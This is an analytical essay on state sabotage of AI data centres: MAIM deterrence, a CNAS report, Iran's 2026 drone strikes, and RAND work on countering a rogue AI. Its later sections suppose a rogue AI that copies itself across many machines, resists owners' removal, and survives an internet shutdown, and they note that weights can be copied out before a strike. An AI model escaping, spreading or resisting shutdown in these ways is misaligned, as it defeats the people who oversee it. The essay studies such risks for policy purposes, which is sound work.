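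Supporters answer that states would have strong motives to attack and could do so. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI companies is lax. It also argues that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. These are good reasons to expect attempts at sabotage, but they do not show that the damage would last or that both sides would agree on what justified the sabotage.

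The short public version of the proposal, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the bargain less attractive to a rival. It describes MAIM as a way to maintain strategic advantage and calls for the United States to promise retaliation against any rival project aiming at superintelligence. China could reasonably read this as a demand that it alone stop, and doubt that stopping would end the pressure.

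RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster. This would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would do little about a rival losing control of its own system. It also conflicts with MAIM, because the threat of sabotage is less of a deterrent to a country whose AI industry can withstand an attack.

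### The report said to propose bombing China

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that a former American official wanted the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. They were describing *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked in the Obama White House. The report considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China.

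None of its nine recommendations is to bomb anything. The closest is for Washington to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to steal or copy AGI technology if China gets it first.

Stokes considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as saying that conventional munitions could destroy the data centers.

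The headline *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, from an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is therefore misleading. Stokes wants officials to work out in advance whether and how they would intervene, which is different from recommending an attack. Still, a government with a plan ready may find it easier to order an attack.

The report also contains good arguments against a strike. CNAS says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. AGI might also emerge gradually, or without outsiders noticing. A government waiting for a clear moment to attack might strike a harmless project, or act only after the finished system had been copied elsewhere.

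*Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Although the newspaper does not set Chinese policy, its response points to a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to treat the threat of sabotage as a known rule that keeps both sides safe, but the Global Times saw even a discussion of strikes as evidence of American aggression.

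### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Drones targeted three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the vast new AI campuses to become valuable military targets too.

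The attack supports the claim that data centres are exposed. UNIDIR notes that many are as large as a small city, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect from missiles. Their owners have plans for natural disasters but did not design the buildings for war.

The attack is much weaker evidence of what a strike can achieve. UNIDIR gives no figures for the damage, the outages or the time Amazon needed to recover. TechRadar says the strikes disabled American military capabilities, but UNIDIR knew of no public information showing whether these data centres directly supported military operations. Even good outage figures would be hard to apply to a hidden AI project, because a cloud company can move many customers' work to another site before repairing the first, while a project training a model on thousands of connected chips may have no other suitable site.

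In war, an attacker may lawfully target a building that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves both an army and a hospital could meet this test. UNIDIR says lawyers should assess that advantage without considering backup facilities. It also asks whether data can be a military target, how far governments must separate military from civilian computing, and whether technicians could lose their civilian protection. Cloud services can run across borders, so a country at war might want to attack a data centre in a neutral state.

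Those rules govern conduct during a war. A government that bombed a secret AI project in peacetime would first need a legal basis for using force. In 2001 the United States could cite an attack that had already happened. Training an AI is not an armed attack, so a claim of self-defence would depend on predictions about what the finished system would do and how soon. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

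### Camps and data centres as targets

| | Al-Qaeda's camps before 2001 | A state's large hidden data centre | Easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a strike destroys | Tents, huts and anyone present | Chips and electrical and cooling equipment | Data centre |
| Replacement | Months, with cheap materials | Months if spare chips are available, otherwise possibly years | Data centre |
| Escape before the strike | People can leave within hours | The building cannot move, but a copy of the AI can leave | Data centre early in training, camp once there is a useful AI to copy |
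| The host's retaliation | A weak army far from the United States | Possibly nuclear weapons | Camp |
| Harm to others | Families and nearby villagers | Staff, and people who share its power or services | Camp, unless the data centre is remote and separate |
| Confirming success | Hard to tell who died | Visible damage, but copies may survive elsewhere | Data centre for the hardware, neither for the threat |

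American commanders did not think the Afghan camps were worth an expensive missile, but a data centre is. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3 billion, and losing them could stop a project. But an attack on the power supply might leave the chips intact, and the owner could move them to another building.

**Replacement.** Al-Qaeda opened a new camp the year after the 1998 strikes. Replacing a cluster of AI chips could take much longer for a country cut off from Taiwan's factories, which make most of them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

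But it might not need to. A state could take chips from its public data centres and restart the secret project with them. For China, 100,000 chips would be about 9% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributed to it without tracing them to particular owners. With enough chips and power, construction can also be fast. xAI says it took 122 days to build the first version of Colossus, which had 100,000 chips.

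Better training methods shorten the delay further. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, and a share *s* of the chips survives, a state that gets no new chips can return to its earlier level of capability after log(1/*s*)/log 3 years. Destroying half the chips sets the state back seven or eight months, and destroying 90% sets it back about two years. These figures assume the surviving chips can still work together. The attacker's AI would also improve during the delay, so a strike might preserve the attacker's lead for longer than it kept the state from regaining a dangerous capability.

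An attack can also lead a state to hide its next attempt better. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The United States spent far more on holding ground to stop al-Qaeda from rebuilding than on destroying the camps. A government trying to stop a data centre from reopening has a cheaper option in controlling the supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences for sales and resales, inspections to catch smuggling, and chips that report their location and shut down in an unauthorised country. Similar controls would not have worked on the camps, because nobody could have restricted the supply of tents. Chip controls would be much less effective against a state that made its own chips or already had a large stock.

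**Escape before the strike.** An AI's weights are much easier to move than al-Qaeda's trained men, who had to cross borders that police could watch. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a portable drive, and a connection carrying one gigabit per second could copy them in less than two hours.

Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a strike after months of work might erase only the last few hours of it. A rival might already have a stolen copy. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning, circulated inside the Trump White House, that none of the new American data centres was safe from Chinese spies. China would have the same worry about its own sites.

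The best time to attack is therefore early in training, when there is little worth copying. But that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. A public ultimatum gives a host time to comply, but also time to hide the weights.

The weights are useless without suitable hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the full Llama model takes at least eleven of them. A compressed version needs fewer but works somewhat less well. After a strike, watching for chips might still limit how many copies could run, even if nobody could find all the weight files.

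**Retaliation and harm to others.** The Taliban could do little to retaliate when the United States fired missiles at al-Qaeda's camps. China could respond to a strike on its hidden compute with missiles, cyberattacks or, in the worst case, nuclear weapons. It could also attack American data centres, which are just as exposed. A country that relies heavily on AI has more to lose from starting such an exchange. The danger to bystanders depends on the site. Bombing a remote building might kill only its staff, while attacking a power station that also supplies a city could shut down hospitals and water pumps.

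**Confirming success.** After the 1998 strikes, American officials struggled to establish whether they had killed bin Laden. A burnt-out data centre with no power would be easier to assess from the air, but the pictures would not show whether the work had stopped. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. Satellite images showed the craters, but officials disagreed about whether the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months or years. Inspectors also could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and an AI's weights would be far easier to hide.

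### When a request or a court order would do

Most of this comparison concerns a state's secret project, but other hosts may not want to protect what they shelter. Arsenault and Bacon's tests of a host's will and capability help identify which hosts would have to be coerced.

| Situation | The host's position | Nearest type of haven | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state runs a secret project | Supports it and could stop it | Government-sponsored | Bargaining, inspections, sanctions and chip controls |
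| A company hides a project from its own government | The government opposes it and can stop it | None, once police know | A search warrant or court order |
| A rogue AI uses machines without the owner's knowledge | The owner would probably remove it | None, once the owner knows and can act | A request to the owner |
| A rogue AI resists the owner's attempts to remove it | The owner opposes it but cannot stop it | Contested | Technical help, or cutting the network or power with the owner's consent |
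| A state protects a rogue AI that it finds useful but cannot control | Supports it but cannot remove it | Government-enabled | Persuading the state to accept help |

A state running its own project fits the typology least well, because the host and the group are the same. The Taliban could in principle have given up bin Laden and kept their government, whereas a state that believes its survival depends on AI would have to give up its own programme. Coercion could work, because the state has the power to shut the project down, but it would have to fear the threat more than it fears falling behind its rivals. Inspections that applied equally to both sides might remove some of its fear of falling behind.

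Force makes little sense against a company that does not know a rogue AI is using its machines. A cloud provider can suspend an account, disconnect a server or switch off part of a building without killing anyone.

A request can still fail, because the owner might not believe the warning or might find the AI profitable. If the AI had copied itself to several companies' machines, the first shutdown could alert the other copies, so the authorities might need to contact all the companies at once. Some owners would be in unfriendly countries, and American warnings to Iran and Russia in 2024 did not prevent the ISIS-K attacks there. If an owner refused, its government could order a shutdown. Foreign force would become a serious option only if that government also refused or failed, and the danger was grave enough to justify the risk of war.

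### A rogue AI already on many machines

If a rogue AI had already spread widely, removing its copies one at a time would be difficult. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it was running on 1,000 machines and each owner had a 99% chance of removing it completely. On average, ten copies would survive, and any of them might spread again. However, the AI could spread only to machines with enough computing power to run it.

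*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI. It assumes that the AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world, and that it threatens the survival of the government or of huge numbers of people. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

| Measure | How it might work | Why it might fail |
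|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids on the ground | Buildings shield equipment, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | The internet has many alternative routes, and people need it too |
| Releasing other AI programs | They hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources | They might be ineffective or escape control themselves |

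Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable. A worldwide pulse would probably require hundreds of nuclear explosions, and nobody can predict how much equipment would survive. The pulse could also destroy the power and communications people would need to fight the AI. Even a successful internet shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and someone would still have to remove them.

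He left out missile strikes because they seemed too hard to carry out globally. He also excluded local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, although he thought they would probably be essential to a broader response. His pessimism is therefore about last resorts in an extreme case, and he considered preventing that case far more important. He also assumed that the AI could keep functioning without people to maintain its machines, but today's large clusters need people to maintain them.

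Starting in spring 2025, RAND also ran four exercises in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

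Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could rule out the response it needed.

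The organisers made attribution important by withholding the culprit's identity in the first half of the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. The exercises offer some evidence of which decisions officials would find difficult, but they cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would succeed.

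The players found some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, including strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But Smith and colleagues report that players doubted the government could shut down specific systems quickly. Private companies own many of them, and some robots come from abroad. The government would need the owners to identify which machines were behaving strangely, and often to switch them off.
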